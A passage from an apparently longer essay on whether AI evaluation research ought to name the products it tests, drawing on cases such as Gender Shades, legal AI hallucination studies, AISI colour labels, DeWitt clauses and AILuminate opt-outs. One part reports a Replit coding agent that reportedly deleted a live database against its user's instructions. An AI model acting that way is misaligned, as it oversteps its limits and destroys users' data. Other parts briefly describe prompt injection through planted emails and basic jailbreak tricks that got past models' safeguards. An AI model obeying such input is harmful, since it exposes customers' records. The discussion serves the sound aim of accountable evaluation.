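Researchers may also leave out a name because they fear a lawsuit or the loss of their account. Bailey and colleagues note that a vendor may take legal action against a researcher who discloses a vulnerability in its product. Licence terms can add to the risk. These risks to the researcher have no bearing on what the vendor deserves. If they determine whether a product is named, the vendors most willing to take legal action get the most protection.

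Authors can check whether fairness is what keeps them from naming a product by asking whether they would name it if the vendor promised not to retaliate. If they would, they are withholding the name because they fear retaliation.

Researchers sometimes withhold a company's name because they owe it confidentiality. *SoK* (2026) reports tests of security products at a commercial laboratory and leaves the vendors unnamed because such laboratories owe their clients confidentiality. *Ethical Interviews in Software Engineering* (2019) discusses companies whose staff agree to be interviewed, and gives the example of two researchers who disguise a firm as "a Nordic manufacturer of manned helicopters with about 1500 employees", although almost anyone in the trade could identify it from that description. In both settings, the company let the researchers in and could reasonably expect discretion. A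 group that only subscribed to Agent B owes its vendor no such discretion, unless the terms it accepted require it.

Prudence can be a good reason to withhold a product's name. A small university group may be unable to afford even a lawsuit it would win, and if it loses access it can't test the next version. But it should give that reason openly. Buyers learn something useful about the vendor if the group says the licence forbids naming the product, but not if it presents the same decision as fairness to the vendor.

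### A right of reply

A right of reply lets the vendor correct mistakes and supply missing context, and readers still learn which product failed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes outside audits of leading AI companies, treats this as part of procedural fairness. At defined points, companies could correct factual errors in draft findings, add evidence and respond to preliminary conclusions. The auditors would control these opportunities to prevent undue influence. They would also document the replies and include them in the final record where appropriate.

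Suppose the group testing Agent B sends the vendor all 30 failed logs and sets a deadline for a reply. The vendor points out that in four of them the mock database listed two customers under one email address, so the agent had replied to a correct address. The group checks, agrees and reports 26 failures, with a note explaining the change. The vendor also writes that it blocked the planted instruction in an update last week. The group has not tested the update, so it prints this as the vendor's statement. The paper names Agent B, gives the date of the test and includes the vendor's reply.

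The vendor gets to contest the evidence but not to stop publication. Without that limit, it could use its right of reply to delay or soften the result. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) recommends a public registry of audit results partly to avoid "the bias from pre-publication review". Researchers who depend on the vendor for access are the most exposed to this pressure, so they have particular reason to set the deadline in advance and record every change they make in response.

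*Privacy Washing*, by contrast, named companies without notifying them, on the grounds that the policies were public and the findings were unvalidated candidates, though it invites corrections. It adds that advance notice and a response window would be appropriate once experts had validated the method. This order seems wrong. The paper acknowledges that any individual finding may be false, and a company named in a false finding is well placed to spot the error, so notice is most valuable before validation, when the findings are least certain.

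Researchers can also let a vendor reply when they withhold the product's name, and the reply can still remove errors. But readers can't compare the vendor's answer with the product they use. A reply also can't make up for a convenience sample, whether or not the product is named. In the example of the ten email agents, that would require testing the other seven.

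## What naming has changed, and what unnamed results leave undone

Buyers can act on a result that names the product. Naming it may also push the vendor to fix the product, but that is harder to establish. The best-known attempt to measure this effect dates from 2018 and concerns software that classifies faces in photographs as male or female.

### Gender Shades and its follow-up

In May 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial services, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells Face++. The photo collections in common use showed mostly light-skinned people, so they built a more balanced one, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, in which 46.4% of the people had darker skin. The services misclassified the gender of up to 34.7% of the darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men.

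*Gender Shades*, an audit published in February 2018, named all three companies it tested. Each had received the paper, with the company names removed, on 19 December 2017, about seven weeks before the *New York Times* reported the results.

Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test on 21 August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing*. They included the three named companies and two that Gender Shades had not covered, Amazon and Kairos. In the table, the gap is a service's error rate on the group of faces it handled worst minus its error rate on the group it handled best.

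| Company | Named in Gender Shades? | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 points |
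| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 points |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months, IBM first. Their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points, but all five services still performed worst on that group.

### Why the follow-up can't isolate the effect of names

A controlled test of naming would give a group of companies the same audit results, publicly name a random subset, and then retest them all. Gender Shades instead chose companies for reasons such as market share and influence, and named every company it tested.

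There are also no earlier figures for Amazon and Kairos. In August 2018 both did about as badly overall as the named companies had in May 2017, which suggests that not all of these services improved over time. But both may have started out even worse and improved too.

Kairos comes closest to the missing comparison, a company that knew about the problem but wasn't named. It had responded publicly to Gender Shades, so the follow-up tested it, and its service still misclassified 22.5% of darker-skinned women. However, Kairos was a small private company and may have had less money than Microsoft or IBM to fix its service.

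The naming also came with private notice and a published method. IBM already had results from an updated service when Gender Shades became public, so its repairs began before its name appeared in the press. It may have acted because it expected to be named, or because it wanted to fix a fault it had been told about. According to a commentary in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, the audit also showed developers a technique for finding and reducing such errors. A paper without names could have presented the same technique.

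The retest used the same photographs, so the companies might have improved on that set more than on faces in general. They didn't have the photographs, but the original paper gave enough information to rebuild the set, and IBM tested its service on a replica. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while the retest found 16.97%. IBM had counted only answers with a confidence score of at least 99%. Because the audit named IBM's service, outsiders could compare the company's figure with an independent one and find the reason for the difference.

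The audit probably contributed to the repairs. IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their updates, and the companies improved most for the group the audit had highlighted. It is unknown how much of this was due to naming the companies.

### What the companies repaired later

Amazon was in the comparison group until the follow-up named it, and it then updated its service. When Raji and colleagues tested Amazon and Microsoft again in October 2019, both had their smallest disparities in gender classification, the task on which earlier audits had named them. Amazon is a second example of a company that improved its system after being named, though the size of the improvement is uncertain because the 2019 test used different photographs.

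The same study found that the companies' disparities were larger on tasks that no public audit had covered. Raji and colleagues suggest that audits may give companies a reason to fix only what the auditors measured. NIST found disparities in another use of the technology, checking whether two photographs show the same person. The 189 face recognition algorithms it studied in 2019 wrongly matched Asian and African-American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces, depending on the algorithm.

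Some of the consequences had little to do with accuracy. Amazon shareholders who wanted the company to stop selling face recognition to the police cited Gender Shades in a letter. In June 2020, Amazon announced that it would pause police use for at least a year, Microsoft said it would not sell to the police until there was a national law, and IBM left the market. These announcements followed large protests over racial equity in the United States, so it is hard to credit them to the audits.

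The pressure also harmed people outside the companies. To address the weaknesses that Gender Shades had found, IBM built a new collection of faces from photographs on Flickr, a photo-sharing site, without giving the people in them a chance to consent.

### A named study that others could correct

More recent evidence comes from AI tools that answer lawyers' questions. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which have long dominated legal research in the United States. Both companies advertised their tools as a remedy for hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive claimed that the company's method reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

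Each product answered 202 questions. The researchers had registered the questions publicly before the test so that they couldn't pick ones that made the products look bad. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it made a false statement or cited a source that didn't support its claim. They counted it as incomplete if the product refused to answer, missed the question or gave no source for its key claims. People with legal training graded every answer by hand, and a separate grader agreed with them on 85.4% of a sample of 48.

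| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI (LexisNexis) | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research (Thomson Reuters) | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% |

The general-purpose model GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) in LLRX, an online journal on law and technology. The legal tools did better, but none had a rate close to zero. The questions were deliberately hard, so the figures don't estimate how often the tools fail in ordinary use, but they are enough to test the advertising.

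That test depends on naming the product, because a finding that "Tool A" hallucinated on 17% of questions would not have contradicted anything LexisNexis had promised. Magesh and colleagues could also show how the promise might be true in a narrow sense. When they asked Lexis+ AI about the opinions of a judge who never existed, it gave a wrong answer but linked to a real case, which another judge had decided.

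The first version of the study led to a dispute over which product the researchers had tested. That version tested Ask Practical Law AI but not AI-Assisted Research, because Thomson Reuters had turned down three requests for access to the latter. Lawyers reach both products through Westlaw, the company's research platform, and several law schools describe Ask Practical Law AI as a Westlaw product. But it searches only guides to legal practice written by the company's lawyers, not the general body of cases and statutes. This limit explains why it so often failed to give a complete answer, and made it a poor stand-in for Westlaw's main AI research tool.

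After the first version came out, Thomson Reuters gave the researchers access to AI-Assisted Research. They asked it the same questions between 23 and 27 May 2024 and rechecked every answer they had classed as a hallucination. AI-Assisted Research was accurate about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI, but it also hallucinated about twice as often. Length may partly explain the hallucinations, since its answers averaged 350 words, against 175 for Ask Practical Law AI, and a longer answer has more room for a mistake.

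If the first version had called the products A and B, nobody outside the team could have objected that B was the wrong one to test. Thomson Reuters would also have had less reason to give access to a product it had refused three times to provide. A smaller correction followed. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, had summarised the preprint with a rate of more than 34% for Westlaw, and the journal version gives 33%. Magesh and colleagues also released their questions, the tools' answers and their own grades, apart from a random half that they held back for future tests, so critics can dispute individual grades as well as the choice of product.

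The correction did come late for Thomson Reuters. Until the second test, readers could easily have assumed the results for Ask Practical Law AI applied to Westlaw's main research tool. Naming made that confusion more damaging, but it also made it possible to correct.

Names and dates have also helped readers judge whether results apply to newer versions of a product. Magesh and colleagues finished testing LexisNexis's tool in April 2024, and they state that their results don't cover the second generation, which was released later. With that release, LexisNexis said its promise was "not perfection", but still claimed that all linked citations were free of hallucinations. This is more modest than the earlier advertising, though nothing shows that the study caused the change. In 2026, LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* advised readers to treat the study with caution because the flaws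 appeared to be in older versions.

### From colours to names at the UK's AI institute

The UK government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, at first used labels instead of model names. In May 2024, it published results for five language models already in public use, calling them Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow (AISI, 2024). It asked them more than 600 expert-written questions about chemistry and biology, and gave them hacking exercises and software tasks. It also tested all but Yellow on whether they would answer harmful questions.

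Some of the differences between the models were large. Purple and Blue completed between 20% and 40% of the software tasks that would take an expert less than an hour, while Green completed fewer than 10%. Green also answered up to 28% of the harmful questions in AISI's private set when testers asked them directly. When testers used basic tricks to get around the safeguards, all four models answered almost every harmful question at least once in five attempts.

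The missing names matter relatively little for the tricks, since every model tested had much the same weakness. They matter more for Green's 28%, because a company that had built a product on one of these models would have wanted to know whether it had chosen Green, but couldn't find out.

AISI shared detailed findings with each developer so that it could improve its models. Developers could therefore fix problems without publicity, but outsiders could not check whether they had. Raji and Buolamwini could retest the systems from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii a year later because Gender Shades had named the companies. Only AISI, or a developer with its own results, could do the same for the model labelled Green.

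AISI did not explain in its May 2024 post why it withheld the names. It may have wanted to protect its relations with developers, or to avoid directing attackers to the most vulnerable model. The second reason would be rather weak, since the tricks worked on all four models. AISI carried out the attacks through the connection available to ordinary customers, so it did not need special access.

The institute published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, and its 2026 evaluations name the model. It is hard to tell what changed, because the 2024 post doesn't explain why it used colours instead of names. If the aim was to keep developers cooperative, the institute may have decided that they would still cooperate if named. If the aim was to withhold help from attackers, naming a model would require more care over which details to publish.

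### Evaluators who need permission

Evaluators can name only the products they can test. Gender Shades tested services that any developer could sign up for. An institute that wants to test a model before release, or with its safeguards switched off, needs the developer's help, and in the UK that help is voluntary. In September 2026, AISI was reportedly refused access to Claude Mythos 5.1, a model from the AI company Anthropic.

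A developer that refused may have been worried about security or short of time, so a refusal doesn't show that it objected to being named. An institute that depends on voluntary access still has a reason to soften its reports, and colour labels are one way to do that. The institute used names in 2026, which suggests that it doesn't always give in to this pressure.

Magesh and colleagues met the same obstacle in the legal study, which covered an ordinary commercial market. AI-Assisted Research was at first available only to law firms. Newer products, such as Harvey and Vincent AI, were even harder to get access to than the two large companies' products. The law firm Paul Weiss, which has annual revenue of more than $2 billion, did its own evaluation of Harvey but published no figures, so smaller firms that can't afford such a test learn nothing from it.

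A table of named results can favour vendors who keep testers out. The first version of the study reported a hallucination rate for LexisNexis's product but not for Westlaw's main research tool. Researchers can reduce this advantage by reporting that they asked for access and were refused, as Magesh and colleagues did. Buyers can then ask the vendor why it refused.

### What a registry of named reports can show

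Individual studies cover a handful of products, while the Agent Incident Registry collects many people's reports about AI agents. Kumar and colleagues closed it to new records on 5 September 2026 for their analysis. They started with 602 candidates from sources such as security advisories, court records and the press, and had 487 records after merging duplicates. Each record needs a source that the curators could open and a quotation that supports the claim.

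A buyer can learn from such a record what a particular product has done. In July 2025, for instance, a coding agent from Replit reportedly deleted a live database, although its user had repeatedly told it not to make changes. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. They described this as a real-world exploit, but Kumar and colleagues classify it as a demonstration because there is no documented harm to a customer. A business considering either product can ask the vendor what it has changed since.

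The number of records per vendor is much less informative. The registry groups events by how they became public, and the proportion that harmed someone varies greatly between groups.

| How the event became public | Records | Records with actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| An attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| A failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| A researcher's report through responsible disclosure | 199 | 2 |
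| A research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

A vendor that welcomes reports from researchers and lets them publish will collect entries in the third row, nearly all of them without a known victim. A vendor that discourages reports may have few entries of any kind. Comparing vendors by their number of records would therefore make the more open one look more dangerous.

The counts also depend on who is looking for failures. In 336 of the records, a generative AI agent itself took the action, and one research website was the first source for 75 of these. The ten largest sources account for about half. Without those ten, the share of records with actual harm rises from 24% to 40%. If one prolific researcher started studying a different company's agents, that company's total could jump without any change in its products.

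The registry also has no usage figures, so readers can't compare vendors fairly. Suppose one vendor has 20 records and a million customers, while another has 2 records and 10,000 customers. The second has fewer records but ten times as many per customer. The registry also rarely shows how well a product's protections work, partly because people seldom report failed attacks. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources don't show whether a safeguard held.

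Unnamed results would be hard to fit into a collection like this. The curators found duplicates partly by matching vendors and dates. If one group reported that "Agent B" forwarded customer records and another reported the same fault in a named product, the curators couldn't tell whether they had one flaw or two. They also couldn't connect the first report to a later repair.

Collecting named claims has its own risks, because an entry means only that a source met the registry's evidence rules. Kumar and colleagues did not reproduce the events, and 30 records rest on secondary reports. Their employer sells security products for AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in how buyers see agent failures. They disclose this and plan a correction process independent of the employer, but it was not running when they closed the catalogue. Until it is, a vendor that disputes an entry must complain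 to a company that may sell protection against that vendor's product.

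## Licence terms and vendor consent

The events in the Agent Incident Registry were already public, so its curators could name products without anyone's permission. Researchers who run their own tests usually open an account with the vendor and accept its terms. Those terms may forbid running the test, publishing its results or republishing the product's output. The researchers may therefore have to leave the product's name out of their paper, whether or not they think naming it is fair to the vendor.

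A benchmark ban is a licence term that forbids testing a product or publishing the results. In the database industry it is called a DeWitt clause, after the researcher whose tests are said to have prompted it.

### David DeWitt and Oracle

In 1981, David DeWitt's group at the University of Wisconsin was finishing an experimental database machine and had no standard way to measure its speed. DeWitt, Dina Bitton and Carolyn Turbyfill wrote a test, also ran it on commercial products, and published the results in 1983, naming the products.

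Oracle's database did badly. The blog post *That time Oracle tried to have a professor fired for benchmarking their database* reprints the figures, where lower is better. Oracle scored above 300 on three tests that combined tables without an index, while the commercial version of Ingres, a rival, scored between 1.8 and 2.6. Another commercial system, the IDM/500, also scored above 300 on these three tests but was among the fastest on most of the others. Oracle had the worst figure of any commercial product on every other test too.

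Accounts of what followed grew more dramatic over time. In *The Wisconsin Benchmark*, a draft chapter from about 1991, DeWitt wrote that the chief executive of one company repeatedly contacted DeWitt's department chairman to complain about unfair treatment. In that passage he named neither the executive nor the company, and he didn't mention any demand that he be fired. In Dyck's *DB Test Pioneer Makes History* (2002), DeWitt said that Larry Ellison of Oracle had told the chairman, "You have to fire this guy". DeWitt was recalling, some twenty years later, a call that someone else took. The blog post adds that Ellison banned Oracle from hiring Wisconsin graduates, but gives no source beyond "it's said".

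The clause's origin is also uncertain. DeWitt told Dyck that "everybody soon inserted this clause" except IBM. Olsson and Xin, in *Eliminating the Anti-competitive DeWitt Clause for Database Benchmarking*, a post from the data company Databricks, credit Oracle with inventing it but cite Wikipedia. Neither account quotes a licence from the 1980s. The evidence is firm by April 2003, when Moran, in *The Devil's in the DeWitt Clause*, quoted the ban in the licence for Microsoft's SQL Server and listed Oracle and Sybase as vendors with similar terms.

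Researchers adapted by testing the products without naming them. A paper might compare a new design with "DBMS-X" (DBMS stands for database management system). Olsson and Xin call the clause a primary reason for these labels and for many benchmarks going unpublished. They sell a database product and were campaigning against the clause, but their explanation is plausible, since "DBMS-X", like "Scribe B", keeps readers from identifying the product.

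DeWitt believed the names had made his benchmark matter. Vendors responded with new figures at each release, and the large differences of 1983 gradually disappeared. Without names, he wrote, people would most likely have dismissed the work as "an academic curiosity". To avoid another fight, he and his colleagues developed two later benchmarks for databases with many simultaneous users and tested only one system with each. Neither attracted much interest, and he came to regard this caution as a mistake. Like the evidence from Gender Shades, his account lacks a comparison group. He also says the later benchmarks attracted little interest partly because neither produced a single number that people could easily compare.

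### The case for a vendor's approval

Moran, who set out to argue the vendors' side, quotes a reader who works for a vendor as saying that the clause stops people from publishing poor results caused by a badly configured database. One wrong setting or missing index can change a result dramatically, and a tester with an agenda could misconfigure the database on purpose. If the vendor must approve publication, it can check the configuration first.

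The serving limits that Stenstrom and colleagues uncovered show that AI evaluators face the same problem. But a vendor with the right to approve results can also block accurate ones and release only the flattering figures. In the Small Datum post *DeWitt Clause vs the public cloud* (2021), a database engineer accepts that people will get benchmarks wrong but doubts the vendors' motives, because vendors have not always aimed at the truth in their own published tests.

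A vendor can address the configuration problem without a veto over publication. IBM's licence, as quoted in the post about Oracle, lets anyone publish results if they disclose the complete method, use the latest updates and follow IBM's tuning advice. An AI vendor could similarly require testers to report the model version, settings and serving route. The tuning condition would need more care, because buyers who keep the default settings want to know how the product performs with them.

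### Reciprocal clauses

In November 2021, Databricks removed the benchmark ban from its terms and added what it called a "DeWitt Embrace Clause". Under this clause, if a competitor tests Databricks or pays someone else to do so, any benchmark ban in the competitor's own terms no longer applies to Databricks. Databricks may then test the competitor's product and name it.

Databricks had an immediate interest in this because it had just published a comparison that favoured its product over its rival Snowflake's. Snowflake replied within days that anyone could repeat Snowflake's own result for about $300.

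Small Datum compared the terms of the large cloud companies that month and found no common practice. Amazon's AWS allowed customers to publish benchmarks on reciprocal terms. Microsoft barred customers with a competing service from using its own unless they waived their ban on benchmarks. Google had introduced a ban in October 2020 and did not let competitors run benchmarks even for private use. Oracle required approval to run a benchmark and to publish the results. The author says he is not a lawyer, and these terms may have changed since.

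Reciprocity helps companies that have products to test. A university group that wants to test Agent B has no product, so it has no benchmarking ban of its own to lift in return. If Agent B's vendor forbids benchmarking, the group benefits only if the vendor drops the ban for everyone, as Databricks did.

### Provider P

Reports on AI systems now use labels such as "Provider P" for unnamed vendors, as database papers have used "DBMS-X". When Stenstrom and colleagues prepared their results for eleven AI systems, they reviewed the providers' public terms on 31 August and 7 September 2026. The review covered OpenAI, Anthropic, the two infrastructure companies they had used directly, and OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to other companies' models, together with the companies behind it. They released a dated record for each provider.

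The researchers found no explicit ban on publishing aggregate comparisons for any of the routes they name. One other company's terms expressly forbid benchmarking its platform or services. The researchers call this company Provider P, include none of its raw outputs and make no claim about its performance as a provider. They say they will not name it without written permission.

Provider P served Qwen3.6-27B, the model that had scored so differently through two other companies. Through Provider P it scored 68.27, about six points above the better of them. Each company's service was tested only once, so the gap between the top two may be due to chance. Still, Provider P forbids benchmarks and did well on this one, which is a reason to doubt the inference in the post about Oracle that IBM probably has the faster database because it isn't afraid of published benchmarks.

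Customers also lose useful information, because a company choosing where to run Qwen3.6-27B learns which two services could not handle the full test but not which one could.

Without the serving company's name, this row of the researchers' results describes a system that is only partly identified. They kept the row, because dropping it would have made the study look better than it was. They call it the one row that a third party can't reproduce even in principle. A replicator could try every company that serves the model but would not know which of them the published score belongs to. (The other rows are hard to reproduce as well, because the tasks are private.)

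The researchers did not contact any vendor before publication or offer a right of reply. If asked, Provider P might have agreed to be named, or pointed out that its sales contracts allow benchmarking. The omission also matters for the named vendors, because several compete with the researchers' employer, which sells AI systems to businesses, and some of the named systems scored below 50 out of 100. Contract terms determined which company stayed anonymous but did not make the results fairer to the others.

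### AILuminate and its opt-out list

Stenstrom and colleagues read vendors' terms without contacting the vendors. MLCommons, a benchmarking organisation with members from industry, universities and civil society, deals with vendors directly. Its AILuminate test sends a chatbot 12,000 hidden prompts in each language, covering twelve hazards such as violent crime, self-harm and privacy. It grades the chatbot from Poor to Excellent, mostly by comparing its share of unacceptable answers with that of a reference system.

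For the first version, MLCommons picked the four vendors it thought were of greatest public interest: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to *AILuminate* (2025), MLCommons added Mistral because it planned a French edition, and used OLMo, an older model from a non-profit, as a control. Companies that sponsored the work could choose whether to be included. According to its FAQ, MLCommons worked with vendors to select one leading model and one cheaper or more accessible model from each.

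MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* names every system in its English results, including those that did poorly. It graded OpenAI's GPT-4o Good, Mistral Large Fair when tested through Mistral's ordinary API, and OLMo Poor. Mistral Large rose to Good with an extra filter on its answers, which is useful to know for a company that has already bought it.

MLCommons set out a policy for later versions in 2025. Developers get a practice test and advance notice that their systems will be included. MLCommons says this balances developers' interests with the need to cover as much of the market as possible without delay. Its announcement does not specify how many days' notice developers get.

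The policy gives vendors advance warning but little chance to contest the evidence. They receive a report of their grades but can't see which prompts their system failed, because MLCommons keeps the official prompts secret to stop developers from training on them. A vendor can ask MLCommons to investigate if its official grade differs greatly from its practice grade. An investigation may expose a technical fault, but the vendor can't point to a particular answer and argue that the judge was wrong.

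Vendors can avoid a published grade. Under the heading "Opt Out", MLCommons lists three systems that met its requirements for inclusion but received no published grade: xAI's Grok-3-Preview-02-24, Tencent's Hunyuan-TurboS-20250226 and NVIDIA's Llama 3.3 49b Nemotron Super. Their providers either explicitly prohibit benchmarking or asked MLCommons to omit the results. The list doesn't show which reason applies to which company, so it isn't evidence that any particular one bans benchmarking.

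Letting vendors ask to be left out could distort the published grades. The online practice test uses the same automatic judge as the official test and about half as many prompts, and MLCommons describes its results as a very close approximation of the official ones. A vendor could take the practice test, expect a bad grade and ask to be left out. There is no evidence that xAI, Tencent or NVIDIA did this, but if some vendors do, the remaining systems will look safer than the market as a whole. MLCommons could reduce the problem by requiring vendors to decide whether to be included before they see any practice results.

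Outsiders can't easily fill the gap with MLCommons' own materials. Its *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* prohibit publishing results from the practice test, or even from the small open-source demonstration version. A researcher who ran the public prompts on Grok 3 and published a score would therefore break MLCommons' rules, and perhaps xAI's terms. MLCommons has a reason to restrict publication, since unofficial scores could come from careless tests or from systems trained on the practice prompts. Database vendors defend the DeWitt clause with much the same argument.

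### Names without results, and results without names

MLCommons also publishes results without names. In May 2025 it announced trial tests in Chinese, and its page for that edition lists grades for fifteen systems, labelled "SUT 1" to "SUT 15" (system under test). Three received Very Good, ten Good and two Fair. The page also names the three opted-out systems, without grades.

A business that uses Grok 3 can learn from this page that xAI did not take part. The business learns nothing new about the chatbot's safety, but it can ask xAI why it did not take part and request other test results. A business that uses one of the fifteen graded systems can see that most of them did reasonably well, but not whether its own was one of the two graded Fair.

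The opt-out list is therefore more useful than the unnamed grades for holding a vendor to account, but less useful for judging the market. A buyer can't learn from either how a particular product performed. An opt-out list also works only if the testing body decides in advance which products belong in the benchmark. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a vendor refused or the testing body left the product out.

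MLCommons used labels in the Chinese edition because the benchmark was still in development, not because vendors had objected. AIwire's *MLCommons Announces AI Safety v0.5 Proof of Concept* (2024) reports that MLCommons' first safety test, in April 2024, also rated more than a dozen anonymised systems to show how the ratings worked. MLCommons has also removed the names from a draft benchmark for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. This is a better justification than most for withholding names, because it stops applying once the benchmark is reliable enough for official grades.

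### Terms that restrict safety tests

The review by Stenstrom and colleagues suggests that in September 2026 neither OpenAI nor Anthropic explicitly banned customers from publishing aggregate comparisons. But safety tests often require prompts that the vendor prohibits.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, found that leading AI companies' terms prohibited independent testing for most of the sensitive flaws. The companies' usage policies generally forbid anyone, including researchers, from using prompts that draw out harmful answers. A company can respond to a breach by closing the account or taking legal action. Some researchers had already lost accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal.

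Suppose Agent B runs on a model with such a policy. The stored tasks with ordinary customer emails should comply with it. The tasks with a planted instruction to forward customer records might break it, even though the customers are fictitious and these tasks reveal the most serious failure. The group could then lose its account for running the part of the study that the public most needs.

A vendor's terms may let customers publish a failure rate but not the text behind it. The three medical scribes' terms differed on this, which is one reason Fox and colleagues withheld all the notes. For Provider P, the researchers withheld both the raw outputs and the company's name.

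Longpre and colleagues also describe less visible effects. Some researchers share findings only with close contacts because they don't know what they may publish, and others choose milder attacks to avoid trouble. Researchers with friends at a company seem to get access more easily. These observations come from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, so they show that the problems exist but not how common they are.

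### Safe harbours for independent evaluators

A safe harbour is a promise to protect people who follow agreed rules. Longpre and colleagues propose that AI companies offer two kinds to researchers who study their released products in good faith.

The legal safe harbour would protect researchers from legal action if they follow the company's vulnerability disclosure policy, the rules it sets for outsiders who look for weaknesses. The technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension. Because a criminal could claim to be a researcher to get around the safeguards, the proposal would let companies have trusted universities or non-profits approve accounts. Alternatively, a company could keep its normal enforcement but give suspended researchers a clear way to appeal.

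Both commitments would be voluntary. When Longpre and colleagues proposed them in March 2024, some companies had access programmes for selected researchers, and OpenAI invited outsiders to test models before release. Longpre's team did not consider such programmes adequate substitutes, because the company chooses who takes part and may favour people who share its views. A vendor can therefore have a programme for outside researchers and still offer no protection to a group that simply buys a subscription.

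A safe harbour would also not settle whether researchers may name the product. If it protects only those who follow the vendor's disclosure policy, the vendor can use that policy to control what they publish and when. This could bring back the approval right that makes the DeWitt clause objectionable. To avoid this, the safe harbour would have to state that researchers may publish their findings and name the product after a fixed period, whether or not the vendor agrees.

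### Whether leaving out the name is enough

Researchers sometimes leave out a system's name to comply with contract terms, but many of these terms, read literally, don't mention names.

| Kind of term | Example | Does leaving out the name satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| No publication of results without approval | SQL Server's licence in 2003 | Probably not, since an unnamed result is still a result |
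| No benchmarking | Provider P in 2026 | No, the test itself breaks the term |
| Publication allowed under set conditions | IBM's licence | Not needed if the tester meets the conditions |
| No republication of outputs | Some AI scribes | No, the tester has to withhold the text |
| No prompts that draw out harmful answers | Leading AI companies in 2024 | No, the prompts break the term |

The SQL Server licence forbade customers to disclose "the results of any benchmark test" to any third party, which seems to cover results published under a label such as "DBMS-X" as well as those that name the product. Leaving out the name wouldn't cure the breach, but it may protect the researchers in practice. The vendor may not notice, may not care, or may find it hard to show that a result nobody can connect with its product reduced its sales.

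It is uncertain how far a vendor could enforce such terms. The answer may depend on the country, on whether the customer is a consumer or a business, and on whether a court thinks the public interest in the result outweighs the contract. It may also depend on which version of the terms applies, because a vendor can add a ban after the test but before publication. Stenstrom and colleagues warn that private order forms may override the public terms they reviewed, so two customers of the same company may have different rights. They describe their review as a precaution, not legal advice.

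US Department of Justice guidelines from 2022 state that "good-faith security research should not be charged", but they concern only prosecution and don't stop a vendor from suing for breach of contract or closing an account. They also cover only tests for a "security flaw or vulnerability". Testing with the emails that made Agent B forward customer records would probably qualify, but it is doubtful that a test for invented refunds would, because no attacker is involved. Longpre and colleagues want the same protection for safety research in general, which would remove that distinction.

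A researcher who mentions AILuminate has to consider its trademark, but it is less clear whether MLCommons' publication rules could bind someone who runs the open-source prompts without using the name.

Whatever the legal position, Stenstrom and colleagues say they withheld Provider P's name because its terms forbid benchmarking. Readers can therefore ask any company that serves the model whether it has such a term.

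## Releasing outputs without revealing the product

The researchers who withheld Provider P's name say that nobody outside their team can reproduce its score. But "reproduce" can mean at least three different checks. Withholding the name rules out only one, and withholding the outputs rules out another. Releasing the outputs restores that check, but readers may then work out which product they came from.

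### Three ways to reproduce a result

An outsider can recompute a published result from the released outputs. For Agent B, the outsider would apply the group's rules to the 100 logs and see whether 30 of them count as failures. This lets the outsider check the counting without having an account with the vendor or knowing its name.

To re-run a test, the outsider gives the same tasks to the same product. This checks whether the failures are typical of the product or came from an unlucky run. The outsider needs the product's name, version and settings as well as the tasks.

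An outsider who has only the instrument can also apply it to a different product. The results may help that product's buyers, but they can't show whether Agent B really failed 30 tasks.

The table shows which checks remain possible, assuming that the authors have released the instrument.

| What the authors withhold | Recomputing the numbers | Re-running the same product | Applying the instrument to another product |
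|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Yes, while the same version is available | Yes |
| The name | Yes | Only if someone works out the name | Yes |
| The outputs | Only the arithmetic, if the authors list their verdicts | Yes, but with no original logs for comparison | Yes |
| The name and the outputs | Only the arithmetic, if the authors list their verdicts | Only if someone works out the name | Yes |

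The WMT organisers withheld only the names of three translation services, whereas Fox and colleagues withheld both the scribes' names and their notes.

Recomputing a published result doesn't always give the same answer. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* rechecked archived results from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code. Regrading the archived test logs gave the original verdict in 5,999 of 6,006 cases. For 1,929 of these cases, the researchers also reran the tests on the agent's stored code, and 23 verdicts differed from the archive.

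Nine of the 23 needed a web page that the isolated test machines couldn't reach, and seven followed a change to the list of required tests. The researchers didn't find the cause of the other seven, which didn't recur on a second machine. The best version of the agent kept its rank, but it had led by 13 tasks out of about 200, and a smaller lead might have been reversed.

Re-running a hosted product is less dependable, because the vendor can change it without telling anyone. Suppose someone repeats Agent B's 100 tasks six months later and counts 18 failures instead of 30. Knowing the product's name would not be enough to tell whether the vendor had improved the product, the agent had a luckier run, or the original group had made a mistake.

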